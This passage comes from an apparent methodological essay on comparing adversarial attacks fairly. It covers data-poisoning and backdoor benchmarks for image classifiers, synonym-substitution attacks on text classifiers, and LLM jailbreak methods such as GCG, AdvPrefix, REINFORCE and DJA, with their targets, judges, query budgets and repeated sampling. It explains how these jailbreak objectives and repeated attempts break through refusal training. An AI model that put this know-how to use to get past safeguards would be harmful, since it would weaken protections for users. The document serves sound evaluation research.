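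Mazeika and colleagues also adapted four older methods for HarmBench using insights from GCG. One was AutoPrompt, which they describe as similar to GCG except in how it selects candidate tokens. Averaged over the same 19 open models, GCG succeeded on 54% of all text goals and AutoPrompt on 44%. Because the two attacks now have so much in common, this is close to a comparison of a single component, and it's decent evidence that GCG's way of selecting candidates is better. The 44% is much weaker evidence about the version of AutoPrompt that Shin and colleagues published in 2020.

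PAP, an attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, originally used a model specially trained to do the rewriting. That model hadn't been released, so Mazeika and colleagues had little choice but to prompt an ordinary model instead. The 17% average they reported is for this substitute version.

### Data poisoning in 2020

The same dispute had come up several years earlier in work on image and text classifiers. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) examined attacks that slip altered images into a classifier's training data. Some make the trained classifier mislabel one chosen image, while others, called backdoor attacks, make it mislabel any image that carries a small patch.

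The published experiments had little in common. Feature collision, an attack that makes the altered images resemble the chosen picture in the classifier's internal representation, used 50 altered images. Convex polytope, which surrounds the chosen picture's representation with those of several altered images, used five. The convex polytope paper claimed an improvement over feature collision, but it strictly limited how much its own attack could change any pixel, while feature collision only had a penalty for large changes. The two papers also tested different, narrow selections of image-class pairs.

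Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated each attack's original setup as closely as they could, except that they drew images and classes at random and ran 100 trials. They then changed one thing at a time. Routine data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training images, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target image cut feature collision to 7%. The two attacks also swapped places in the ranking when the size of the dataset varied but the poisoned share stayed at 1%, so even a fixed percentage is an unreliable way to equalize budgets.

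They then built a benchmark that uses the same randomly assigned pictures, training procedure, number of altered images and pixel limit for every attack. In the "pretrained" columns below, the victim starts from a network already trained on other images, and the attacker has access to that network. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small images.

| Attack | Recreated original setup | CIFAR-10, pretrained | TinyImageNet, pretrained | CIFAR-10, from scratch |
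|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 49% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 3% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 3% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not run | 85% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not run | not run | not run | 26% |

Convex polytope beats feature collision on CIFAR-10 but does much worse than it on TinyImageNet. Bullseye Polytope, a newer attack, is clearly the strongest on both datasets when the victim is pretrained. When the victim trains from scratch, Bullseye Polytope almost never works on CIFAR-10, and Witches' Brew does far better. On TinyImageNet, however, Bullseye Polytope succeeds in 44% of from-scratch trials, against 32% for Witches' Brew. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the attacks are hard to rank, and call for a varied set of benchmarks rather than a single one.

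Most of the settings that Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed are part of the environment an attack runs in. Someone who plants images on the web doesn't choose the victim's optimiser or network, so giving every attack the same ones is fair, and each attack kept its own way of making poisoned images. The pixel limit is closer to a template. The original feature collision attack had no such limit, and Schwarzschild and colleagues had to drop its penalty term and enforce the limit instead. They justify this by the attack's stated aim of producing images that look normal. The original version had failed to do so when it turned a cat into something unrecognisable, which weakens the case for exempting it from the limit.

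They were less consistent about settings that an attack's original paper had not considered. They left Witches' Brew out of the pretrained settings because its paper had not considered them, but they tested feature collision and convex polytope on victim models trained from scratch, even though the original papers had used only pretrained victims. A practitioner can conclude from the scores near 1% that these attacks pose little threat to a model trained from scratch, but the scores are poor evidence about the ideas behind the attacks.

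### Search procedures for text attacks

A group at the University of Virginia had meanwhile encountered the problem in attacks on text classifiers. These attacks replace words with synonyms until, for example, a film-review classifier labels a negative review positive. Because the new text must mean the same as the original, an attack needs constraints on acceptable replacements as well as a search procedure.

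*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of altered texts over several generations. Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It ranks the words in a text by importance and replaces them one at a time. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but its minimum similarity between a word and its replacement was 0.5, against 0.75 for GeneticAttack, so it could choose from more replacements.

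In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues ran both search procedures under the same constraints on 1,000 film reviews. Both attacked BERT, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to classify the reviews. They ran the comparison once with TextFooler's own constraints and once with much stricter ones, which they had set by asking people whether the altered text kept its meaning.

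| Search procedure | TextFooler's constraints | Stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% (77 queries) | 10.6% (27 queries) |
| GeneticAttack's | 95.0% (3,226 queries) | 12.0% (4,432 queries) |

GeneticAttack's search has the higher success rate under both sets of constraints, the opposite of what the published rates had suggested. Its 1.4-point lead under the strict constraints could be chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce its 3.9-point lead under TextFooler's constraints. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, about twenty times as much as changing the search did.

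Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler owed its higher published rate to lenient constraints. Their experiment rules out a better search as the reason, and the size of the constraint effect makes their explanation likely but doesn't quite prove it, since they didn't run either search under GeneticAttack's original constraints. Leniency is also hard to measure on a single scale. When they asked people to rate on a five-point scale whether the original attacks had preserved a text's meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, perhaps because TextFooler also checks the similarity of whole sentences. Both fell short of the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation of text attacks, reports that most of them fool classifiers but often produce unnatural text and fail to preserve the original label. If the label has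 changed, the classifier's new answer may be correct, so counting such cases is not a valid way to measure success.

This component comparison did not control for the number of queries. GeneticAttack's search used about 42 times as many queries as TextFooler's under the loose constraints and more than 160 times as many under the strict ones. The result might have reversed again if both searches had had the same query limit.

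A few months later, several of the same researchers took this up in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020). They tested search procedures in three fixed search spaces, each defined by a source of replacement words and a set of constraints, and recorded success at different query budgets. Like the earlier paper, they divided an attack into separate parts, and they based their similarity thresholds of 0.9 on its findings. They also used TextAttack, a software package that lets researchers change the search procedure without changing anything else.

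They complained that earlier papers tended to introduce a new search and a new search space together. Their most serious example is *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which claimed to beat GeneticAttack but had dropped the requirement that the text keep its meaning. They also showed how much a less restrictive search space could raise the success rate. On Yelp reviews with BERT as the victim, the best of ten search procedures succeeded on 47% of texts in the most restrictive space, while a procedure that replaced words in random order reached 72% in the least restrictive one.

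Holding the search space fixed required some changes to the attacks. Two of the search procedures, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, combine parts of two altered texts, and the original versions didn't check whether the result still met the constraints. Yoo and colleagues added this check and, for the genetic algorithm, allowed up to 20 retries before falling back on one of the two parent texts. Nobody had proposed these modified versions, but without the check both procedures would have searched a larger space than the others.

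Using three spaces also showed whether a procedure's advantage in one carried over to another. The table compares TextFooler's way of ranking words with the genetic algorithm, again with BERT as the victim. The second column lists the sources of the replacement words.

| Texts | Search space | TextFooler's ranking | Genetic algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GloVe | 17.0% | 21.8% | +4.8 |
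| Film reviews | WordNet | 54.0% | 65.6% | +11.6 |
| Film reviews | HowNet | 53.6% | 80.0% | +26.4 |
| Yelp reviews | GloVe | 33.7% | 37.6% | +3.9 |
| Yelp reviews | WordNet | 54.3% | 62.1% | +7.8 |
| Yelp reviews | HowNet | 91.9% | 89.3% | −2.6 |

The genetic algorithm usually wins, as Morris and colleagues had found, but its lead on the same film reviews ranges from 5 to 26 points depending on the search space. That lead is largest with HowNet, yet the algorithm's only loss is also with HowNet, on Yelp reviews, where it used thirty times as many queries as the winner. The loss is small enough to be chance, but the spread among the film reviews is too large for that. A benchmark with only one of these spaces would therefore have misled readers about how much the choice of search method matters.

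The genetic algorithm beat TextFooler's ranking, but it still was not a good choice. A simple beam search, which keeps the eight most promising texts at each step, did at least as well in 14 of 15 combinations of victim, dataset and search space, and used fewer queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts, and methods that rank words by importance, including TextFooler's, for long texts or tight query budgets.

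## How differences in generated targets distort a comparison

Most attacks build their own targets, so two attacks with the same goals can aim at quite different outputs. Whether this distorts a comparison depends on what the target is for.

In GCG, the target only guides the search. The opening "Sure, here is a limerick about a lighthouse" does not count as a success by itself, because the judge checks whether the response contains a limerick. Another attack could use the target "Here's a short poem" and be judged by the same criterion.

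In other attacks, the target defines success. Suppose an attacker plants false passages in a database that a question-answering system consults, to make the system name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The attack succeeds only if the system answers "Sydney". The same holds for an attacker who wants a classifier to label a cat as a truck, or who injects an instruction to make an assistant delete a file.

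Write $t_i$ for the target that an attack uses with goal $g_i$, and $r_i$ for the final response. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{guide}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i, g_i), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{define}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i, t_i).$$

The left-hand formula doesn't contain $t_i$, so attacks with different targets still aim for the same outcome. Target construction is therefore part of the method, and a whole-pipeline comparison should let each attack keep its own. In the right-hand formula, changing $t_i$ changes the task. For example, Sydney is probably an easier false answer to plant than Reykjavik, because that mistake is common in ordinary text. Targets of this sort therefore belong to the environment, along with the goals.

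The scoring rule determines which case applies. If an evaluator counted GCG as successful whenever a reply opened with "Sure", that opening would define success, and an attack that aimed for a different opening would fail even if it got the model to write good limericks.

### Choosing a better phrase

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual target, "Sure, here is", has two faults. First, a model may produce it and still not comply, either stopping there or answering a harmless version of the request. When they wrote the phrase into the reply themselves, outright refusals vanished, but the success rate was not much better than GCG's. Second, the phrase is unnatural for some models. Llama 3, for instance, rarely begins a reply with "Sure" but often begins with "Here".

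AdvPrefix replaces the phrase with an opening chosen for each request and victim model. Models without safety training write several answers to the request, and the program cuts them into candidate openings. For each candidate $y$, it estimates $a(y)$, the share of continuations that a judge considers harmful once the victim model's reply starts with $y$. It also computes how likely the victim is to produce $y$ given the starting prompt $x_0$. It then favours candidates with a high value of

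$$20\log a(y) + \log p(y \mid x_0).$$

The first term rewards openings that lead to the response the attacker wants, and the second rewards openings the search can reach. An attack can also aim at several openings at once by maximising their total probability.

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with a 20-token suffix on 50 AdvBench requests and changed only the target. The table gives success rates averaged over four runs.

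| Victim model | Usual phrase | One selected opening | Four selected openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

A single selected opening added 11 to 42 points. The larger rise in the paper's abstract, from 14% to 80% on Llama 3, comes from a variant in which GCG generates a whole 40-token prompt instead of a suffix.

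The choice of target also changed how much a longer suffix helped. With the usual phrase, doubling the suffix to 40 tokens changed GCG's success rate from 13% to 16% on Llama 3 and from 11% to 10% on Gemma 2. With one selected opening as the target, doubling it raised the rate from 55% to 70% and from 42% to 51%. Anyone who tested suffix lengths on these two models with the usual phrase would have concluded that length hardly matters.

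The same judge helped select the openings and then scored the replies, so the openings might have suited that judge's particular mistakes. Zhu and colleagues checked this by rescoring the whole-prompt experiment with three other judges. The selected openings did better under every judge and on every victim model, but the gain ranged from 44 to 70 points on Llama 3 and from 6 to 21 on Llama 3.1.

### Doing without a fixed phrase

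Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, go further and let the aim change during the search. Their objective is the expected score of the victim model's replies, where a judge gives each reply $y$ a reward $R(y)$ between 0 and 1:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\big].$$

Nobody can add up all possible replies, so the attack works with a handful. It estimates the direction of improvement as

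$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x).$$

The bracket compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. The search makes replies that score above this average more likely and the rest less likely. GCG's usual objective is the special case where the only reply is the fixed phrase and its reward is 1.

The handful contains up to four replies: the usual phrase, a random sample, the victim model's most probable reply, and the most probable harmful reply the search has found so far. Most of the benefit comes from the last two. On Llama 3, adding the random sample to the usual phrase left GCG's success rate at about 35%. Adding a harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the most probable reply raised it to 73%.

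Geisler and colleagues tried the new objective on HarmBench's 200 ordinary goals with two search procedures, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD treats tokens as adjustable blends, follows the gradient, and converts the result back into text.

| Victim model | GCG, usual phrase | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, usual phrase | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
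| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

All ten pairings improved, by 5 to 38 points. But this experiment is slightly less controlled than the one with AdvPrefix, because ordinary GCG returns the last suffix it reaches, whereas the REINFORCE version returns the best one it has found and rejects changes that would make a harmful reply harmless again. Some of GCG's gain may come from these two differences.

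A bigger concern is that GCG's rewards came from the same Llama 2 classifier that later computed the success rate. Mazeika and colleagues forbid this in HarmBench and supply a second classifier, built on Mistral 7B, for use during a search. On one set of human-labelled replies, the Mistral classifier made 51 errors and the Llama 2 classifier made 41, with only 26 in common. PGD took its rewards from the Mistral classifier, mainly to save memory, and gained 16 points on average, compared with 25 for GCG. The gap may reflect GCG's access to the final judge or the difference between the searches. PGD's gains on the Gemma models, up to 30 points, are hard to attribute to exploiting the judge.

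### Five sets of targets at 300 steps

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang et al., 2025) compares several of these approaches. The paper's own attack, DJA, draws its targets from the victim model. In each round, it samples at least 30 replies to the current prompt at a high temperature, and GPT-4o scores them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and willingness to comply. DJA takes the best reply that is harmful enough, uses its first 20 tokens as the target, and adjusts the suffix for up to ten steps. The new suffix changes what the victim model tends to write, so the next round starts with fresh samples.

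DJA was compared with four earlier attacks, all limited to 300 steps and scored in the same way, but the attacks still differed in other respects.

| Attack | What it aims at | Candidates per step | Tokens changed per step | Starting suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | The usual phrase | 512 | 1 | One letter repeated |
| I-GCG | A longer phrase in which the model also calls its reply harmful | 256 | Up to 7 | Prepared in advance on an easy request |
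| AdvPrefix | Openings selected for the victim model | 512 | 1 | Exclamation marks |
| COLD-Attack | A weighted sum of the target's likelihood and the suffix's fluency | 8 | All, by continuous adjustment | Random |

The wording in the second row, known as harmful guidance, is often cited as an improvement on "Sure, here is". This comparison can't show whether it is, because I-GCG also changes more tokens at a time and starts from a prepared suffix. GCG and AdvPrefix are much more alike. Apart from the target, they differ mainly in the starting suffix and in that AdvPrefix attacks with four openings per request and reports the best result.

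The success rates below are for 100 AdvBench requests. REINFORCE comes from a supplementary comparison with the same budget.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 27% | 19% | 22% |
| I-GCG | 15% | 89% | 47% | 62% |
| AdvPrefix | 25% | 33% | 21% | 37% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 51% | 13% | 89% |
| REINFORCE | 27% | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| DJA | 100% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

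Xiu and colleagues report an average of 25.5% for GCG, but its four rates average 27.5%, so AdvPrefix's average of 29% is only 1.5 points higher. On Llama 3, they found AdvPrefix 17 points worse than GCG, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found it about 42 points better. They also found REINFORCE worse than GCG on Llama 3, the reverse of what Geisler and colleagues found.

The shorter search may be one reason. Zhu and colleagues gave GCG 1,000 steps, and a selected opening may take longer to reach than the usual phrase. The goals and scoring also differ. But neither point explains why plain GCG, with the smallest budget of the three studies, did better here than in the other two (42%, against 13% and 35%). Until someone reruns the attacks with one implementation and several budgets, the size of AdvPrefix's advantage on Llama 3 is unknown, as is whether it helps or hurts in short searches.

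DJA's lead is too large for such doubts to explain away, but its moving targets don't account for all of it, because DJA also lengthens its suffix when it gets stuck and stops as soon as it succeeds. In a separate test with no limit on rounds, it reached 100% success on all 40 models, though one goal took 926 rounds. That result mostly measures how long the attack takes, as Xiu and colleagues acknowledge, because the search continued until it worked.

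Sampling targets from the victim model also lets DJA adapt to a defence. With a perplexity filter in front of Llama 3, DJA draws its targets from the filtered system and still succeeds on 87% of goals, while GCG succeeds on none. GCG's zero is poor evidence of what it could do after a small change, as Boreiko and colleagues' results with an adapted GCG and a different filter show.

### When the judge loses sight of the goal

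Letting an attack use its native target is fair only if the judge scores every attack on the shared goal. DJA, for example, takes its targets from text the victim model writes, which may be harmful but not what the request asked for. The comparison's fairness then depends on whether the final score penalises a change of subject.

Xiu and colleagues combine GPT-4o's five scores, each between 0 and 1, as

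$$0.4\,H + 0.15\,(R + U + A + C),$$

for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, non-refusal and coherence, and they count 0.6 or more as a success. They maintain that a response needs a high score on all five, so that off-topic harmful text fails. The formula doesn't bear this out. A response with full marks for harmfulness, non-refusal and coherence scores 0.7 and passes even with zeros for relevance and usefulness. The harmfulness prompt doesn't show GPT-4o the original request either, so the largest component can't detect a change of subject.

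It is unclear how often this happened. Xiu and colleagues checked some responses by hand and thought the scores reasonable, and GPT-4o would presumably give an off-topic response a low score for non-refusal as well. Although all the attacks were scored with the same formula, a lenient scorer is more likely to help DJA, because DJA's targets are replies that the scorer has already rated highly, while GCG's target is always an opening that repeats the request. Requiring a minimum relevance score would close this gap in the scoring with almost no extra work.

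### Crossing the searches with the targets

To find out whether one attack beat another because of its search or its targets, evaluators have to run each search with both sets of targets.

Here is an invented example. Search A comes with targets 1 and search B with targets 2.

| | Targets 1 | Targets 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search A | 60% | 80% |
| Search B | 45% | 70% |

As published, A scores 60% and B scores 70%. B leads because its targets are much better. A's search is better with either set of targets, by 15 points with targets 1 and by 10 with targets 2, but a reader who saw only the published scores would naturally credit B's search for the lead.

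To divide the 10 points between the two parts, turn attack A into attack B one part at a time. Changing the targets first adds 20 points, and then changing the search takes away 10. In the other order, changing the search takes away 15 points, and then changing the targets adds 25. The order affects the answer, so the usual solution is to average over both:

$$\text{targets: } \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 25) = +22.5, \qquad \text{search: } \tfrac{1}{2}(-10 - 15) = -12.5.$$

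The two contributions add up to the 10-point lead. This way of dividing a total, called the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It needs more data than a simple comparison. With 100 goals per cell, and treating the four runs as independent, each contribution has a margin of error of about nine points, so the evidence against B's search would be only moderately strong.

In a real case from Geisler and colleagues' table, GCG with the REINFORCE objective scores 73% on Llama 3 and PGD with the usual phrase scores 57%, a lead of 16 points. The same averaging attributes +25 points to the objective and −9 to using GCG instead of PGD. The −9 is an average of two opposite results. PGD leads by 22 points with the usual phrase, while GCG leads by 4 with REINFORCE, though that 4-point lead could be chance. In the invented example, A's search is better whichever targets it uses, but on Llama 3 nobody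 can say which search is better without naming the objective.

Zhu and colleagues' results show a similar reversal on Gemma 2. They compared GCG with the AutoDAN that writes readable prompts token by token, not the genetic algorithm of the same name. AutoDAN leads by 20% to 7% with the usual phrase, but GCG leads by 51% to 36% with openings selected by AdvPrefix. The experiment used only 50 requests, and AutoDAN's prompts were five times as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. Still, the ranking in a benchmark that imposed one kind of target on both attacks would have depended on which of the two it chose.

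Researchers can swap fixed targets between attacks by copying a list of strings. DJA and REINFORCE have no such list, because their objectives depend on what the victim model writes during the search, so the evaluator has to transfer the procedure for making targets instead. Xiu and colleagues built versions of DJA around both COLD-Attack's search and GCG's, and these versions are suited to a crossed experiment.

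Comparisons that seem to isolate the search method need the same care. HarmBench's results for GCG and AutoPrompt come close to isolating it only if both attacks used the same target strings. The appendix's description of AutoPrompt implies that they did, but doesn't quite state it. Target strings also affect stochastic few-shot, an attack in which a language model writes the prompts, because it picks its examples by how likely they make a target string. A benchmark should therefore publish its target strings and list which attacks use them.

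### Easy and hard targets

When the target defines success, the evaluator has to assign the same targets to every attack before any of them runs, because otherwise the attacks are performing different tasks. Swapping targets between attacks afterward, to see how much each component contributes, is not enough.

Suppose two attacks each generate their own false answers and plant them in a question-answering system. Some false answers, like Sydney, are easy to plant, and others, like Reykjavik, are hard. The numbers are again invented.

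| | Easy targets | Hard targets | Share of easy targets | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 30% | 80% | 78% |
| Attack B | 95% | 40% | 40% | 62% |

A's overall rate is $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30 = 78\%$, and B's is $0.4 \times 95 + 0.6 \times 40 = 62\%$. A appears to win by 16 points, although B does better on both easy and hard targets. On an even mix, B would win by 67.5% to 60%. On any shared mix, B would lead by $10 - 5q$ points, where $q$ is the share of easy targets, so its lead would never be less than 5 points.

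Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Testing more questions would make A's false lead look more certain. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the comparison lacks conceptual coherence because the two rates estimate success on different distributions of targets.

If the runs are already finished, an evaluator can sort the targets by difficulty and reweight each attack's results to a common mix. The comparison is then only as good as the sorting. A's "hard" targets may be easier than B's in a way the evaluator hasn't recorded, and measuring difficulty by how often an attack succeeds would be circular. Giving both attacks the same false answer for each question avoids the problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues did the equivalent in their poisoning benchmark by assigning the pictures at random.

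Work on image classifiers offers some standard ways to choose a target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes an average case, which uses a random wrong class, a best case, which uses the wrong class that is easiest to reach, and a worst case, which uses the hardest. Success rates can differ greatly between these cases. If a classifier had nine wrong classes and an attack reached each with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, the attack would reach a random class 50% of the time, at least one class 99.8% of the time, and all nine 0.2% of the time. Real outcomes aren't independent, so the true spread would be smaller, but a best-case rate for one attack still can't be compared fairly with an average-case rate for another.

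Whether each attack may choose its own target depends on what the attacker wants. A vandal who would be happy with any wrong label can pick the easiest class, and finding that class is part of the vandal's skill. The target then only guides the search, so each attack may choose its own. A fraudster who needs a cheque to read as a particular amount cannot switch to an easier target. Similarly, for an assistant that reads email, an injected instruction to add a calendar entry and one to transfer money are different goals, even if a summary table counts both as "unauthorised actions". Attacks that choose between them should be compared on each action separately.

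### When no target can be made

Some pipelines can't produce a target for every goal. A helper model may refuse to write one, or none of the victim model's sampled replies may be harmful enough to use. Dropping these goals and reporting success only on the rest can distort the comparison, even if the attack never really ran on the dropped goals.

Suppose attack A finds targets for 60 of 100 goals and succeeds on 45. Attack B needs no generated targets and succeeds on 55 of the 100. If the evaluator drops the 40 goals for which A found no target, A scores $45/60 = 75\%$ and appears to beat B by 20 points. Over all 100 goals, A's success rate is 45%, which is 10 points below B's.

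The missing goals are unlikely to be a random selection. Helper models refuse the most harmful requests most often, and a victim model that never produces a usable reply is probably well defended on that subject, so dropping these goals leaves the easy ones. Restricting B to the same 60 goals doesn't solve the problem. If B succeeded on 42 of them, A would lead by 75% to 70%, but on goals selected because A could generate targets for them. That result would be of some use to a researcher studying how well A searches once it has a target, but it wouldn't show that A is the better attack.

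Under the threat model, building the target is the attacker's job. If the attacker can't build one for a goal, that goal should stay in the denominator as a failure. DJA follows this rule. When no sample is harmful enough, it doubles the number of samples, up to 100, and the goal still counts among the 100 goals in the success rate. If an attack's paper specifies a fallback, such as going back to "Sure, here is", the evaluator should use it, because it is part of the native pipeline.

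Geisler and colleagues' abstract compares success rates measured on different sets of goals. They attacked a version of Llama 3 that other researchers had retrained with a method called circuit breaking so that it would resist attacks. The abstract reports that their objective raised the success rate from 2% to 50%. The 2% is GCG's rate on all 200 goals, while the 50% covers only goals on which they had already broken ordinary Llama 3, because they used the harmful replies from those successes as starting material. They identify the 50% as a subset figure in a note to their results table, but not in the abstract.

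On all 200 goals, starting from the usual phrase, the new objective reached 23%, which is still a large improvement over the comparable 2%. The better starting material also seems to have helped. Their attack had broken ordinary Llama 3 on 73% of goals. If those goals made up the subset, 50% success on the subset is about 37% of all goals, counting the rest as failures. Even if every success behind the 23% fell within the subset, the usual phrase would have scored about 32% there, so the better starting material added at least 18 points on the same goals.

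The rule is different when the evaluator supplies the target and the target defines success. If the benchmark's designers can't write a plausible false answer to a question, no attack has failed. They should remove the question for every attack before they see any results.

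## Attempts, decoding settings and search budgets

PAIR can send a victim model up to 90 prompts for one goal, whereas Zou and colleagues usually tested GCG on one reply to one finished suffix. An attack with many tries will generally beat one with a single try, even if each try is no more likely to succeed.

### What repetition does by itself

Suppose that every attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and the chance of at least one success is

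$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392, even though each individual attempt still has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

Real attempts often aren't independent. PAIR's attacker model receives each refusal before it generates the next prompt, so later attempts may have a better chance of success, or a worse one if the conversation has stopped making progress. At temperature zero, repeating a prompt should produce the same reply, so sending it 90 times should give no better chance of success than sending it once.

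Goals also differ in difficulty. If goal $g_i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the success rate after $K$ independent attempts is

$$\text{ASR@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big].$$

Putting the average probability into the single-goal formula overestimates the success rate. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success on every goal, ten attempts succeed on 89% of goals. If attempts always succeed on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, the average is still 20%, but ten attempts succeed on only 20% of goals.

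### Generation Exploitation against GCG

Of Chu and colleagues' 17 attacks, Generation Exploitation is the one that changes only the decoding settings. Huang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how each number was produced.

For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues sampled eight replies under each of 49 decoding settings, for a total of 392 replies per goal. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and the judge then assessed that one. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps and generated a single reply to the last suffix under one fixed decoding setting. Generation Exploitation's 89% therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 replies is harmful, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single reply is harmful.

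By the formula above, a goal with a 1% chance of success per reply would almost certainly count as a success for Generation Exploitation and a failure for GCG, so their success rates don't show which attack is better.

For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG selects during its search and counting a success if any of them works. Beyer and colleagues counted GCG's successes in much the same way. Testing 392 suffixes equalises the number of replies but not the computation, because GCG evaluates hundreds of candidates to choose each suffix. An evaluator could instead allow Generation Exploitation only one reply, under a setting chosen in advance. Both comparisons are coherent, but the first applies to attackers who can keep trying and the second to those who get a single chance.

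### The setting or the repetition

Generation Exploitation both changes the decoding settings and samples many times, so its success could come from either. Chouldechova and colleagues separated the two by drawing 49 replies under each of the 49 settings for each of the 100 requests that Huang and colleagues had used, from both the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat.

The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under every setting except the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature.

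Both can be true because goals vary in difficulty. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell on many goals, but more goals moved from almost no chance to a small one. The invented figures below show how strong this effect can be.

| | Chance per reply, 20 easy goals | Chance per reply, 80 hard goals | One reply | Best of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
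| High temperature | 80% | 5% | 20% | 94% |

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gain in success rate comes from combining varied output with many samples, not from the decoding settings alone. This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable. Temperature still matters to an attacker who can both set it and sample repeatedly, because 49 replies at a high temperature are more likely to include a successful one than 49 at a low temperature.

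### Asking the same thing fifty times

If repetition can do this much, an attack that makes many attempts should have to beat plain repetition, but most studies compare such attacks with a single unaltered request. Chu and colleagues, for example, sent each of their 160 questions once and found that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31%, but they allowed most of the automated attacks up to 50 revisions of the prompt per question.

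Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 questions, unaltered, to the same model 50 times each at temperature 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 attacks on that model, a random search called LAA that resembles PRS, had scored 88%, and no other had scored above 72%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, it's hard to claim much for an attack that scores 50% with dozens of attempts when repetition alone scores 83%.

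There are two reasons for caution about the 83%. Some of the 160 questions are close to harmless, so a model may answer them readily, and a temperature of 2.0 is well above what services normally use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. It takes 50 AdvBench requests that Llama 2 7B Chat had refused when asked once, and repeats each one 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally.

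With Qwen3-30B as the judge, at least one reply succeeded on 50% of the requests. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. Matching refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because choosing the best of many replies gives a judge many chances to make a mistake.

The baseline should get as many attempts as the attack and use the same decoding settings. If the victim model runs at temperature zero, resampling achieves nothing, but Best-of-N can replace it. Best-of-N randomly changes the prompt before each attempt, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend it as a stronger baseline in any case.

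### Eleven attacks with the same number of target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks by giving each the same budget of calls to the victim model. Every reply the model generated counted toward this budget, including refusals, replies blocked by a provider, replies from an attack's warm-up phase, and each reply in a batch. For a budget of $B$ calls, the paper defined ASR@$B$ as the share of goals on which at least one of the first $B$ replies succeeded.

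Three of the attacks are sets of hand-written templates. DeepInception sets the request inside layers of fiction, CipherChat encodes it, and CodeAttack presents it as a programming task. Best-of-N needs no helper model, while the other seven, including PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, use a language model to write or revise prompts. He and colleagues ran the attacks against two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and GPT-4o, all at temperature zero, and used Llama Guard 4 to judge the replies.

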